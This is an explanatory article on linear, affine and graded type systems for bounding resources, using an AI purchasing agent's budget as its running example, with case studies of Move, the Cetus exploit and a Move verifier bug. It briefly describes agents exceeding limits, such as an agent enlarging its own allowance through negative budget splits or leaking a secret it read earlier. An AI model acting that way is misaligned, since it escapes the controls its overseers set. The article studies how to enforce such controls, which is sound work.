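# Linear and quantitative type systems for tracking resources across sequences of operations

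## How resource use adds up across operations

A type system is a set of rules for rejecting programs that could misbehave in specified ways. A compiler, the software that turns source code into something a machine can execute, checks these rules before the program runs. Most type systems are designed to prevent mix-ups, such as adding a number to a name. Linear and quantitative type systems also track how many times a program uses a value, or how much of a resource it consumes, so the compiler rejects a program that could run out of money, memory or time.

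Suppose a company gives a software purchasing agent a total budget of $500, and a reviewer has certified that each purchase the agent can make costs at most $60. Ten purchases can then cost $600, which is $100 over budget, even though every certificate is correct.

The certificates together guarantee that n purchases cost at most $60 × n, but none of them limits n. Eight purchases cost at most $480, but a ninth could exceed the $500 budget. The company could set a limit by hand, allowing either eight purchases or ten purchases of at most $50 each. Either rule requires someone to know in advance how many purchases the job needs. The first can also stop the agent far too early, since eight purchases at $5 each would end the run with $460 unspent.

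A better repair is to pass the remaining budget from step to step. Each purchase receives the budget b that its predecessor left, goes ahead only if its price c is at most b, and hands b − c to the next purchase. After n purchases the remaining budget is 500 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ). Every step kept that figure at zero or above, so the total spend cannot exceed $500, however many purchases there are. Eight purchases at $60 leave $20. The agent then has to refuse a ninth at $60 but can still buy a $15 stapler. (If the agent learns the exact price only after ordering, it has to test the $60 ceiling against the budget instead, and then the stapler is out of reach too. The limit holds, at the cost of some money that nobody can spend.)

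AI agents now make purchases, call paid services and open files over long runs of actions, and a person or a program may approve each action separately. Could a type system, or something built like one, bound the money, computing power and access an agent accumulates over the whole run? What would have to be true for anyone to rely on that bound?

### Types and typing judgements

A type describes the values that an expression may produce: the type Boolean covers true and false, the type Number covers 1, 2 and so on. The basic statement in a type system is the typing judgement, which has the form

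Γ ⊢ e : A

and reads "under the assumptions Γ, the expression e has type A". The Greek letter Γ stands for a list of variables with their types. For example, x : Number ⊢ x + 1 : Number is a correct judgement. Typing rules produce new judgements from old ones. One rule allows the conclusion that M + N is a Number, given that M is a Number and N is a Number. No rule gives a type to 1 + true, so the compiler rejects it.

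The rules are useful only if they match what programs do. Language designers therefore prove a soundness theorem, which guarantees that a program that passes the check will not misbehave in a specified way when it runs. According to the textbook chapter *Statics*, types predict some of the behaviour of a program's parts so that the parts fit together, and type safety guarantees that those predictions are correct.

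A judgement can include a budget as a pair of numbers. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022), a survey of one technique for deriving bounds on resource use, annotates a function's type with two quantities, q/q′. Given q units of the resource, the function does not run out, and q′ units remain afterwards. The data going in and out may carry further units, but the purchasing example does not need them. A certified purchase has the annotation 60/0. Any units it does not need are left over, so 500/440 and 80/20 are also correct. In a sequence, if the first step takes q to p and the second takes p to q′, the two together take q to q′.

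With this rule, the compiler can track how much of the company's budget remains after each purchase. Eight purchases at $60 each reduce a budget of $500 to $20. No rule allows a ninth $60 purchase with only $20 left, so a program that makes ten purchases from a budget of $500 has no valid typing. The same program type-checks with a starting budget of $600.

### Checking the parts, then the whole

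A check is compositional if its result for a whole program follows from facts about the parts, without re-examining their code. *Upper and Lower Amortized Cost Bounds of Programs Expressed as Cost Relations* (Flores-Montoya, 2016) describes a cost analysis that computes the cost of each loop or function separately and combines the resulting expressions into the total. With a compositional check, a programmer can replace one purchasing routine with another that has the same annotation, and the code that calls it remains valid.

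Whether this succeeds depends on what the checker records about each part. If it records that each of two steps costs at most $60, it can conclude that together they cost at most $120. Recording only that each step stays within its limit doesn't show whether the two steps together stay within a shared limit, because the record omits how much the first step leaves for the second. Passing the budget from one step to the next supplies that amount.

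Compositional bounds can also be too high. Suppose two orders cost $10 each, plus a $50 delivery fee on whichever ships first. Either order could cost $60, so their separate bounds add up to $120, although the pair always costs $70. Adding worst cases gives a safe bound, but a loose one when the worst cases cannot occur together. Amortized analysis recovers part of the lost precision by attaching potential, an allowance for later resource use, to the data that passes between steps.

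### Checking before the run and metering during it

Instead of using types, the company could install a meter, a counter that subtracts each price from the balance and blocks any purchase the balance cannot cover. This would enforce the cap, but it would reveal the problem later than a check before the run. The introductory computing text OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog* explains that run-time (dynamic) checking finds an error in a piece of code only when that piece executes. The meter would stop the purchasing agent at the ninth chair, when eight had already been delivered and there might be no money left for the desks. A check before the run (static checking) would reject the plan before the agent placed any orders.

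Static analysis covers every possible run of a program. *An Approach to Static Performance Guarantees for Programs with Run-time Checks* (2018) contrasts it with profiling, which measures only the runs that somebody tried. The paper's analysis returns a formula in the size of the input. In one example, a program takes exactly 0.5L² + 1.5L + 1 steps on an input of size L, which is 66 steps when L is 10. The formula depends on a cost model, a table of assumed charges for each basic operation, which the analyser does not check. If a supplier charges $70 for an item that the table lists at $60, the company overspends even though the proof is valid.

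Checking before a program runs rejects some harmless programs. Ten purchases that would cost $20 each total $200, but the compiler rejects them because it counts each one at the $60 ceiling, for a total of $600. A loop that buys paper until the cupboard is full has no fixed number of iterations, so its total spending can't be bounded before the run without further information.

For this reason, practical designs often combine types with run-time checks. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a Rust library for AI agents in which the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. The library enforces the dollar cap at run time by subtracting from the budget and refusing any call whose estimated cost is more than what remains.

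Type systems assume that every participant is a program a compiler can inspect, but, as Sikaroudi observed in *Concordat* (2026), a language model is not one. Limits on the model therefore have to operate while it runs. A compiler can still check the code that a model writes. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent express its intentions as short programs, which a compiler checks before any of them executes. The advantages they cite include no monitoring overhead and guarantees that hold for all inputs, including untested ones.

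### Three kinds of quantity

An agent's spending is easy to add up because the total can only rise. Albert, Correas and Román-Díez (2015), in *Non-Cumulative Resource Analysis*, call such resources cumulative and include execution time, the number of steps and energy among them. The total use of a cumulative resource is the sum of what each operation uses.

Memory behaves differently because a program can release it. If a machine has 500 megabytes and a job has ten steps, each of which occupies 60 megabytes and releases them when it finishes, the sum is again 600, but the job fits because it never holds more than 60 at once. The relevant measure is the peak, which Albert and colleagues define as the largest amount that a program holds in any state of its execution. Their analysis determines which acquisitions can be in use at the same moment, bounds the amount acquired at each point, and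 then removes from the total the amounts that never overlap. On their test programs, this improved on a cumulative analysis by 53.9 percent on average and by 92.9 percent at best.

Comparing the amounts before and after a step will not reveal the peak. A step that takes 60 megabytes and returns them shows a difference of zero, and it still fails on a machine with 50. *A Program Logic for Under-approximating Worst-case Resource Usage* (2025) therefore treats the "high-water mark" as a separate thing to prove whenever a resource can go down as well as up. A checker needs two numbers per step: the net change d, and the peak p above the starting level. When step s runs before step t, the net changes add, and the peak of the pair is

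max(pₛ, dₛ + pₜ).

For the memory job, d is 0 and p is 60, so the peak stays at 60 however long the sequence grows. For purchases without refunds, d and p both equal the price, and the formula reduces to plain addition. In Hoffmann and Jost's notation, the memory step is written 60/60 and the purchase 60/0.

This formula assumes that the steps run one at a time. If all ten run at once, the job needs the full 600 megabytes. *EasyRpl* (2025), a tool for modelling workflows that span several organisations, handles this by combining a cost analysis with an analysis of which steps may run in parallel.

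The terms attached to a quantity can also change its category. A refundable deposit is money, but the agent gets it back, so the relevant measure is the peak amount tied up. Hoffmann and Jost allow for this with negative costs, which represent resources becoming available again.

Access and knowledge belong to neither group, because using them does not use them up. An agent that reads the supplier contracts ten times knows no more than after the first reading, and has no less permission to read them again. For these, a type system tracks where information may flow. *Unifying Linearity and Dependency Analyses* (Choudhury, 2023) sets out the standard model, which goes back to Dorothy Denning's work of 1976. Security levels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two levels have a join, the lowest level at or above both. For example, supplier bids and staff salaries might sit at two medium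 levels that may not share information, with a public level below them and a top level above. A memo based on the bids alone stays at the bids' level however often the agent consults them, because joining a level with itself gives the same level, whereas adding 60 to 60 gives 120. A memo that draws on both bids and salaries belongs at the top level.

The problem in the purchasing example can also arise when no quantity runs out. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one, with permission for each. The second step would be harmless if the agent had not read the secret, so a checker has to carry forward a record of what the agent may have learned, much as it carried forward the remaining dollars.

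The typing rules can stay largely the same while the arithmetic they use changes. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (2026) attaches labels, called grades, to variables. In one instance the grades are natural numbers that count uses exactly. In another they are the security levels Lo and Hi, which combine by join and by its mirror image, meet (the highest level below both). Knowledge can also add up as spending does, because repeated statistical answers about the same people leak a little more each time.

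### Copying a budget and losing one

Passing the remaining budget from one purchase to the next protects the company only if the budget is not copied. Suppose the purchasing agent delegates its work to two helper programs and gives each a copy of the $500 budget. Each helper makes eight purchases at $60 and finds its balance sufficient before each one, but together they spend $960. The earlier proof fails here because it depends on each purchase starting from the balance left by the previous one, and the second helper's starting balance doesn't reflect what the first has spent.

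Logicians have a name for the rule that permits this. Contraction says that if a conclusion follows from two copies of an assumption, it follows from one:

from Γ, A, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, A ⊢ C.

A companion rule, weakening, says that an extra assumption does no harm, so a proof may ignore it:

from Γ ⊢ C, infer Γ, A ⊢ C.

Contraction and weakening are harmless for facts. If it is raining, a proof may use that fact twice or not at all. For a budget, contraction lets a program spend the same money twice, and weakening lets it discard money unspent. Linear logic restricts both rules. Tov explained in *Practical Programming with Substructural Types* (2012) that once copying and ignoring are restricted, it makes sense to read propositions as resources instead of truths.

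Most programming languages let programs copy or discard nearly any data. *Quantitative Program Reasoning with Graded Modal Types* (Orchard, Liepelt and Eades, 2019) describes Granule, an experimental language whose type checker forbids both by default. A general-purpose function that takes x and returns the pair (x, x) produces the error "Linear variable x is used more than once". A function that takes x and ignores it also fails, with an error saying that x is never used.

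The two mistakes are not equally serious. If a helper receives $100 and finishes without spending or returning it, the company loses the use of that money, but total spending stays under the cap. Khan deliberately lets programs drop budgets because doing so can only lead to under-spending. Dropping memory, however, does damage. In the small language that Albert and colleagues analyse, a program that reuses a resource variable without first releasing the memory it held loses its only reference to that memory and can never release it. If each of ten steps takes 60 megabytes and fails to release it, the 500-megabyte machine runs out of memory at the ninth step, as happened with the purchases.

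An agent can still delegate if it splits the budget instead of copying it, say into $300 for one helper and $200 for the other. The parts must add up to no more than the original, and neither may be negative. Sikaroudi reports that an early version of the Concordat library accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by splitting it. An agent with $500 that gave a helper −$100 would have been left with $600.

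## Linear and affine types: values that cannot be copied

Splitting a $500 budget between two helpers keeps the company within its limit only if nobody can still spend the original $500. A type system can enforce this by rejecting programs that use a value twice. The idea comes from linear logic (Girard, 1987), which omits contraction and weakening so that a proof uses each assumption exactly once. Three years later, Philip Wadler based a type system on it in *Linear types can change the world!*. According to the abstract on Wadler's *Linear Logic* page, linear values are like the world because a program can neither duplicate nor destroy them.

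Wadler was concerned with memory. An update can overwrite an array in place if the program holds only one reference to it. Otherwise the update has to copy the whole array first, because another part of the program may still be reading it. A budget also needs a single holder, as the example of the two helpers with copied balances showed.

### Dividing the variables between subterms

Wadler (1993), in *A taste of linear logic*, gives the typing rules and an everyday reading of each. The type A ⊸ B belongs to a function that consumes an A and yields a B. The type A ⊗ B belongs to a pair that contains both an A and a B. Two of the rules are

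pair: from Γ ⊢ t : A and Δ ⊢ u : B, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ (t, u) : A ⊗ B

application: from Γ ⊢ f : A ⊸ B and Δ ⊢ t : A, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ f t : B.

Γ and Δ have no variables in common, so each rule assigns every available variable to exactly one of the two parts of the expression. A third rule, x : A ⊢ x : A, gives a type to a variable on its own. It permits no other entries in the list, so no variable can be left unused.

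Now take a program with one token, x : Token, and a function called buy, of type Token ⊸ Receipt. (Programs can call buy as often as they like, so it needs no place in the list.) To buy two things with the one token, the program would need the judgement

x : Token ⊢ (buy x, buy x) : Receipt ⊗ Receipt.

The checker works backwards from this line. Only the pair rule can produce a pair, so the checker has to divide the list into Γ and Δ and derive both Γ ⊢ buy x : Receipt and Δ ⊢ buy x : Receipt. Only the application rule can produce buy x, and it needs x : Token each time. But the list has only one entry, so either Γ or Δ must be empty, and no rule can derive x : Token from an empty list. The program therefore has no typing derivation, and the compiler rejects it.

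The program would type-check if contraction were allowed. With two tokens y and z, the pair (buy y, buy z) has a valid derivation, and contraction would then merge y and z into one variable x. Bagrel (2025), in *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings*, works through the general case, a function of type T ⊸ T ⊗ T that would turn any value into two. The derivation needs two copies of T in the list, but the rule for functions supplies only one.

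Linear logic has a second kind of "and", because having two things differs from having a choice of two. In Wadler's example, a customer has ten zlotys, and a pizza and a cake cost ten each. The customer can choose either one, which Wadler writes as Pizza & Cake. Having both, written Pizza ⊗ Cake, takes twenty zlotys. The rule for & makes all the variables available to each side, since only one side will be used. Likewise, a program may use its token in both the "if" and "else" branches of a conditional, because each run takes only one of them.

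These rules can already enforce the company's limit. Suppose each token stands for $10 and the agent starts with fifty of them. A $60 purchase consumes six tokens, so eight purchases consume 48 and leave two, which is not enough for a ninth. The checker only matches variables with uses and does no arithmetic, but the program has to carry fifty variables and every price has to be a multiple of $10.

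### The operator that restores copying

A language in which no value could be reused would be unpleasant to program in. The purchasing agent has to consult its price list many times, and no harm comes of it. Girard therefore added an operator, written !A and pronounced "of course A", for values that a program may copy and discard freely. In the rules that Bagrel lists, contraction and weakening return, but only for values with a ! type. Two new rules connect those values to ordinary ones:

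- Dereliction: an !A will serve wherever a program needs an A.
- Promotion: a result of type A becomes an !A, provided that every assumption behind it carries the ! as well.

With these rules, the double purchase type-checks if the program starts with x : !Token instead of x : Token. Contraction turns x into two variables, dereliction turns each of them into an ordinary token, and each half of the pair gets one. Any number of purchases would type-check the same way. Wadler reads !A as an unlimited supply of ten-zloty notes.

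A budget must therefore never acquire the type !Budget, and the condition on promotion ensures that it doesn't. A program can derive a Token from x : Token, but it cannot promote the result, because x has no !. A price list that depends only on other freely copyable data can be promoted. Wadler also shows that every ordinary typed program can be translated into the linear language, despite its stricter rules. An ordinary function, which may use its argument any number of times, becomes a linear function of type !A ⊸ B.

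The choice between one use and unlimited use is coarse. Bounded linear logic, a later system by Girard and two colleagues, refines it by attaching an upper limit on reuse to the !.

### Linear, affine, relevant, ordered and unique

Linear types remove both contraction and weakening. Affine types remove only contraction, so a program may use each value at most once. Relevant types remove only weakening, so a program must use each value at least once. Ordered types remove both rules and also exchange, which lets a proof reorder its assumptions. A program must then use each value exactly once, in the order it introduced them.

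Marshall and Orchard (2023), in *Functional Ownership through Fractional Uniqueness*, distinguish linear types, which restrict what a program may do with a value in the future, from uniqueness types, which guarantee that the value has not been copied in the past.

The table shows what happens when a program tries four things with a budget token.

| Discipline | Copy it | Drop it | Lend it | Split it in two |
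|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rejected | Rejected | The borrower has to hand it back or use it up | Works, and uses up the original |
| Affine | Rejected | Works | As for linear, but the borrower may lose it | Works, and uses up the original |
| Relevant | Works | Rejected | Works, but the lender can keep a copy | Works, but the original may remain spendable |
| Ordered | Rejected | Rejected | As for linear, with a fixed order of use | Works, with a fixed order of use |
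| Unique | Works, but neither copy is unique afterwards | Works | Handing it over and back works; sharing it ends uniqueness | Works while the token is unique |

Relevant types cannot protect a budget because they allow copying, the one mistake that breaks the limit. Uniqueness types protect it indirectly. An agent can copy a unique token, but the copies are no longer unique, so a purchase function that requires a unique token will reject both. Marshall and Orchard note that a value cannot regain its uniqueness once it has lost it.

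In a plain linear language, even reading a token uses it up. Wadler's version of array lookup therefore returns the array along with the value it finds. A function that reads a balance would similarly have the type Budget ⊸ Budget ⊗ !Number. The agent still cannot copy the budget it gets back, but it can copy the number, because knowing that $440 remains doesn't give anyone $440 to spend.

### Rust and Haskell

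The programming language Rust offers a way to avoid the tedium of handing a budget back and forth at every step. Every Rust value has one owner. Assigning the value to a new variable moves it, and the old variable can no longer be used. After `let a = budget;`, writing `let b = budget;` produces the error "use of moved value". A Rust type can opt in to copying, as plain integers do, so a budget type must not allow copying. Rust is affine because a program may drop the value unspent. Khan's Rust library for enforcing dollar caps on AI agents depends on these rules.

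In Rust, an owner can also lend a value, under rules that Marshall and Orchard describe. Any number of borrowers may hold a read-only reference at the same time, but only one may hold a mutable reference, which permits changes, and nobody else may read the value while that reference is in use. If a helper with a mutable reference to a $500 budget spends $60, the owner has $440 when the loan ends. A second helper has to wait until then, so it cannot start from the old balance. Two helpers can change the same record at the same time if each borrows a separate field, such as the company's travel money and its equipment money.

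Many writers describe Rust's ownership as a form of linear or affine typing, but Marshall and Orchard argue that it has more in common with uniqueness, because a value's sole owner holds the only reference to it. The difference matters in Haskell, where linearity is a restriction on functions. *Linear Haskell* added linear types this way, without splitting the language's existing types into linear and ordinary versions. A function of type `Budget %1 -> Receipt` must use its argument exactly once. More precisely, according to the *Linear types* page of the manual for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, the function consumes its argument exactly once if the caller consumes its result exactly once. GHC has supported linear types since version 9.0.1, but the manual still labels them experimental and warns users to expect bugs.

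The linear type restricts the function but not its caller. Linear functions in Haskell also accept ordinary values, which keeps old code usable but lets a program pass a freely copyable budget to two linear purchase functions, each of which would use it once. A library can close this gap with a technique that Wadler used for arrays. The caller supplies a linear function, and the library creates the value and runs the function on it, never returning the value to the caller. If a program can obtain a budget only this way, every budget is subject to the single-use rule.

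### Assets in Move

Financial programs are a demanding test of these ideas, because anyone who finds a way to duplicate a coin can sell the copy. A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers assets on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *Resources* (Blackshear, Dill and colleagues, 2020) describes Move, a language for smart contracts in which money is a linear value.

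They compare Move with Solidity, the contract language of the Ethereum blockchain, using a small savings bank. The Solidity bank keeps a table that pairs each customer with an integer. When a customer deposits money, the programmer has to increase that integer exactly once. If the programmer forgets, the customer loses the deposit. If the programmer increases it twice, the customer can withdraw other people's money. The compiler accepts both mistakes because adding to an integer is always legal. In Move, the deposit function takes a coin and returns a credit, and both are resources, values that a program can move but not copy. A deposit function that loses the coin or fails to return the credit doesn't type-check.

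Blackshear and colleagues list the programs that Move has to reject. Some duplicate a resource by copying it directly, copying it through a reference, or moving it twice. Others destroy a resource by overwriting the variable that holds it, or by returning from a function while a local variable still holds it. If a transaction fails halfway, Move cancels all its effects, so no resource is lost.

The rules apply to bytecode, the low-level code that the blockchain stores and runs. Checking only the source language would not stop an attacker, who could skip the compiler and write bytecode directly.

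Blackshear and colleagues use these rules to prove a conservation theorem, which they compare to the conservation of mass. Any resource that exists after a transaction either existed before it or was created during it by the module (the unit of code) that defines its type. Any resource that existed before the transaction either still exists afterwards or was destroyed by that same module. The proof covers only a part of the language without procedure calls, running on an interpreter that makes its checks during execution. They left a formal treatment of the verifier, the program that checks bytecode before it runs, for later work.

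Move has since replaced its single category of resources with four "abilities" that a type may have. According to *MoveScanner* (2025), asset types usually have "key" and "store", which let the blockchain keep them, and lack "copy" and "drop". Programmers can therefore choose a discipline for each type. A type with neither "copy" nor "drop" is linear, and one with "drop" but not "copy" is affine.

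### What the token is worth and who can make one

Linear typing conserves the tokens but doesn't constrain the numbers inside them. Blackshear and colleagues point out that the bank's deposit function could begin by setting the amount to 7, whatever the customer paid in, and still satisfy every rule about resources. The function that splits a budget has the same weakness. Its type is Budget ⊸ Budget ⊗ Budget whether it correctly splits a budget, for example $500 into $300 and $200, or wrongly returns two budgets of $500. Concordat's early fault, which allowed a helper to receive a negative amount, was a mistake of this kind.

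The types do limit how much code a reviewer has to read. Only the module that defines a resource can create one, destroy one or look inside it. If that module is correct, no other program can break its rules, even one written by a hostile author. The fifty $10 tokens also remove the need for splitting arithmetic, but some module still has to issue exactly fifty of them.

A module can also give the power to create tokens to the wrong party. Move programs often represent such a power as a capability, a value that authorizes whoever holds it to perform some operation. The security company OpenZeppelin describes an attack on one project in which a gate without proper validation let the attacker obtain a genuine minting capability. The minting function accepted the capability and let the attacker create several kinds of token in any quantity. The attacker exchanged them for other assets until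 their price fell to zero. Each check was correct on its own. In a separate review of Move contracts on the Sui blockchain, OpenZeppelin collected four types of flaw that the compiler and basic tests miss, including one that let users withdraw a different coin from the one they were owed.

### The Cetus exploit

Cetus is an exchange that runs on Sui. It keeps pools of paired currencies, where anyone can trade one currency for the other. People who deposit money in a pool receive a position, a claim on a share of its contents. On 22 May 2025 an attacker bought enormous positions for almost nothing and cashed them in. In its incident report, Cetus traced the theft to an incorrect overflow check in an open-source mathematics library. An overflow happens when a result has too many digits for the space the computer reserves for it.

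The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports Cetus's account that about $223 million had been stolen by the time the exchange disabled its main pools, within half an hour of the hack's start. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) ranks it as the largest decentralized finance hack of 2025.

Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) reconstructs the calculation. To work out how many coins someone must pay for a position, the contract multiplies the position's size by a difference between two prices, shifts the product left by 64 bits, and divides. The attacker asked for a size of about 2¹¹³ with a price difference of about 2⁷⁹, which gave a product just over 2¹⁹². The shift took it just past 2²⁵⁶, but the number format holds only 256 bits, so the leading 1 dropped off and left a comparatively tiny number. After the division, the price of the position came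 to one unit of the currency.

The same thing can happen with a display that shows four decimal digits. Shifting 1003 one place to the left gives 10030, but the display shows 0030. A correct check would reject any number above 999. Cetus's library had a check, but its threshold was the equivalent of 9000, so 1003 passed. In binary, the check should have rejected every number from 2¹⁹² upwards, but it rejected only those above 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², which is nearly the largest number the format can hold.

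In one transaction that Dedaub describes, the attacker borrowed 10 million units of a currency through a flash swap, a loan that the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. Move lenders commonly secure such loans with a linear value, an object that the borrower cannot drop and can get rid of only by repaying. The attacker did not need to break this rule. After draining the pool, the attacker repaid the loan and kept about 5.7 million SUI, Sui's own currency.

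The attack did not duplicate any coins either. The attacker withdrew coins that depositors had put in, and Move tracked each one correctly. The contract had sold a huge claim on the pool for one unit. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* quotes Adeniyi Abiodun, a co-founder of Mysten Labs, the company behind Sui, as saying that the fault was not a bug in Move. He is right about the type rules, but Move's arithmetic left an opening. According to Dedaub, a Move program stops when an addition or a multiplication overflows, but a left shift discards the extra digits without an error. Dedaub says this is normal for languages with checked arithmetic.

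The code had been through several audits. Early in 2023 the auditing firm OtterSec found a similar flaw in an earlier version, written for another blockchain, and recommended an overflow check. The developers added one, but introduced the wrong threshold when they moved the code to Sui. Later audits did not catch it. The last, by the security firm Zellic, finished in April 2025. Zellic said in Rekt's *Cetus* that its scope had excluded the mathematics library, which contained the faulty function that the contract took its prices from. Linear types could not have helped, since both the right price and the wrong one are ordinary numbers. Catching the error would have taken a proof about the arithmetic, or a test with numbers as extreme as the attacker's.

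### Escape hatches and faulty checkers

Everything so far assumes that the checker works and that programs cannot bypass it, but most practical languages deliberately provide a way to do so. In Rust, code marked `unsafe` may perform operations that the compiler cannot verify. For example, the standard library function `ptr::read` makes a byte-for-byte copy of any value, including a budget whose type forbids copying. Programmers need such operations to talk to hardware and to build efficient data structures. But in a program that uses them, the guarantee that nobody has duplicated a budget depends on people having reviewed the unsafe code correctly.

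Checkers have bugs too. Two years before the Cetus theft, Mysten Labs had hired Zellic to examine the Move verifier ahead of Sui's launch, and Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Bug* describes a flaw the firm found. The verifier maps which instructions can follow which, then checks every path on the map. If a function was 65,534 instructions long, the map showed nothing after the last instruction. An attacker could pad a function to that length and end it with a jump, and the verifier would not check the code that the jump led to.

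Move's rules did not apply in that unseen code. Zellic wrote a program that dropped an undroppable object, which would have let a borrower take a flash loan without repaying it. Another program paid a debt with a balance of 100, then used a reference it should have lost on payment to take the 100 back. Move's optional second layer of checks, which operates while a program runs, caught the illegal drops but missed the stolen payment. The bug entered the code in October 2022 and affected every blockchain that used Move. Zellic reported it on 25 March 2023, and a fix for Sui's version followed five days later.

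Move's guarantees depend not only on the verifier but also on the validators, the operators whose computers run Sui, because they decide which software enforces Move's rules. After the Cetus theft, the validators froze about $162 million in the attacker's accounts by refusing to process transactions from them, then voted on whether to take the money back. The Sui Foundation reported that validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted for an upgrade that let a designated address act as the attacker's accounts for two specific transactions, without the attacker's signature. A Move program could not have done this, because a contract cannot seize coins from an owner who has not signed.

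## Graded types: counting and measuring use

Linear logic allows a program to use a value exactly once or, if the value has the type !A, without limit. A supplier's voucher that is good for six orders fits neither description. Girard, Scedrov and Scott (1992), in *Bounded linear logic*, replaced the unlimited operator with bounded ones. A value of type !ₙA stays in memory, and the program may refer to it at most n times. In simplified form, four rules control the bound:

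- Weakening: from Γ ⊢ B, infer Γ, !₀A ⊢ B.
- Dereliction: from Γ, A ⊢ B, infer Γ, !₁A ⊢ B.
- Contraction: from Γ, !ₘA, !ₙA ⊢ B, infer Γ, !ₘ₊ₙA ⊢ B.
- Storage: from !ₘA ⊢ B, infer !ₘₙA ⊢ !ₙB.

Contraction still merges two assumptions into one, but the merged assumption must allow as many uses as the two did together. Storage covers results that the program will reuse. If making one B takes m uses of A, then n uses of B take m × n uses of A.

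Girard, Scedrov and Scott announced the system in *Bounded Linear Logic* (1989), placing it between two extremes. Programs without contraction finish quickly but can do almost nothing, while programs with unlimited contraction can do nearly anything but have no realistic limit on their running time. Bounding the number of copies also bounds the running time. The 1992 paper proves that any function from binary numbers to binary numbers that has a type in the system runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input. Conversely, every polynomial-time function can be written in the system.

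Girard and his co-authors considered a cruder alternative, a clock that stops a program with an error message when its time runs out. They dismissed it because the program would always stop on time but might stop without giving an answer. The spending meter has the same weakness. They also admitted that bounded linear logic was too delicate for practical use, and that they knew of no way to control memory by limiting copies.

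### The arithmetic of grades

In 2014 two groups of researchers independently noticed that the bounds need not be numbers. Any labels will do if they can be added and multiplied sensibly. Such a label is called a grade, and the usual requirement is that the grades form a semiring. Choudhury, Eades and colleagues (2020), in *A Graded Dependent Type System with a Usage-Aware Semantics (extended version)*, define this as a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

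- Addition is associative and commutative, and r + 0 = r.
- Multiplication is associative, and 1 · r = r · 1 = r.
- Multiplication distributes over addition on both sides: r · (s + t) = r · s + r · t, and (s + t) · r = s · r + t · r.
- Multiplying by 0 gives 0.

Each part of the definition matches a way of building programs. When a program uses a variable in two places, the checker adds the grades. When it uses a variable inside something it uses repeatedly, the checker multiplies them. A variable the program ignores has grade 0, and one it uses once has grade 1. The laws ensure that the total doesn't depend on how the checker groups the code. For example, if a task uses a voucher once on one line and twice on another, and the program performs the task three times, the checker can compute 3 × (1 + 2) or 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 and gets 9 either way.

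In the typing rules, x :ᵣ A means that x has type A and the program uses it with grade r. A function of type A →ᵣ B uses its argument with grade r.

variable: 0 · Γ, x :₁ A ⊢ x : A

function: from Γ, x :ᵣ A ⊢ t : B, infer Γ ⊢ λx.t : A →ᵣ B

application: from Γ ⊢ f : A →ᵣ B and Δ ⊢ t : A, infer Γ + r · Δ ⊢ f t : B

The term λx.t is the function that takes x and returns t. Here both parts of the expression list all the variables, each part with its own grades, and the rule combines the two lists, whereas the purely linear rules assigned each variable to only one part. The context 0 · Γ is Γ with every variable's grade set to 0.

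Suppose a function called triple places three orders, each of which requires a pair of vouchers. It uses its argument three times, so its type is (Voucher ⊗ Voucher) →₃ Receipt. The program has one reusable voucher, v, and passes the pair (v, v) to triple. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. By the variable rule, v :₁ Voucher ⊢ v : Voucher.
2. The pair mentions v twice, and 1 + 1 = 2, so v :₂ Voucher ⊢ (v, v) : Voucher ⊗ Voucher.
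3. The application rule multiplies by 3, so v :₆ Voucher ⊢ triple (v, v) : Receipt.

The program needs to use the voucher six times. If the supplier accepts it only five times, the checker rejects the program, even though v appears just twice in the program's text.

A grade can also be a range. *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat* (Marshall and Orchard, 2022) gives the example of a function that takes a fallback number and a second number that may be missing. The function returns the second number if there is one and the fallback otherwise, so it uses the fallback zero times or once, written 0..1. If a program calls this function twice with the same fallback, the two ranges are added. The lower ends add to 0 and the upper ends to 2, so the fallback has grade 0..2.

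Most systems also order the grades, so that a program can accept a larger allowance than it needs. The order determines whether the system is linear or affine. Choudhury and colleagues describe a semiring with the grades 0, 1 and ω, where ω means unrestricted use and 1 + 1 = ω. They leave 0 and 1 unordered, because if 0 ≤ 1 held, a program could receive a value with grade 1 and never use it. *Multi-graded Featherweight Java* (Bianchini, Dagnino and Giannini, 2023) makes 0 the lowest grade, so its system is affine. This choice also rules out negative grades, like the negative amounts that let an agent enlarge its own allowance in the early version of Concordat.

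### Grading what a program does

Grades on variables measure how a program uses its inputs. Buying something also changes the world outside the program, which is called an effect. A type system tracks effects by putting a grade on the result. For example, a computation of type T₆₀ Receipt returns a receipt and may spend up to $60.

The wrapper T is a graded monad. An ordinary monad is a type for computations with effects, together with a way to wrap a plain value and a way to run one computation after another. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* traces the graded version to Wadler and Thiemann, who in 2003 combined monads with an older method of listing a program's effects in its type. Shin-ya Katsumata and others later worked out the general theory. For costs, the two rules are

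return: from Γ ⊢ a : A, infer Γ ⊢ return a : T₀ A

sequence: from Γ ⊢ t : Tᵣ A and Γ, x : A ⊢ u : Tₛ B, infer Γ ⊢ let x = t in u : Tᵣ₊ₛ B.

By the sequence rule, a computation of grade r followed by one of grade s has grade r + s. Eight purchases of type T₆₀ Receipt form a program of grade 480. Since 480 is less than 500, the company can accept this program wherever it expects one of grade 500. A ninth purchase raises the grade to 540, and the checker rejects the program.

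Effect grades need less structure than variable grades. In *Monadic and Comonadic Aspects of Dependency Analysis* (2022), they come from a preordered monoid, which has one associative operation, a neutral element and an order that the operation respects. *On Graded Monads, Distributive Laws and Costrong Functors* (2025) explains that effects need this structure to compose. Because the operation is associative, one team can certify the first five purchases at $300 and another the last three at $180, and the total will match a single check of all eight. The neutral element is the grade for steps that spend nothing, such as formatting a receipt.

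### Choosing the algebra

Nothing in these rules depends on the grades being dollars. A different operation in place of addition makes the same rules track something else.

| What the grade tracks | One step after another | One branch or the other | The same step twice |
|---|---|---|---|
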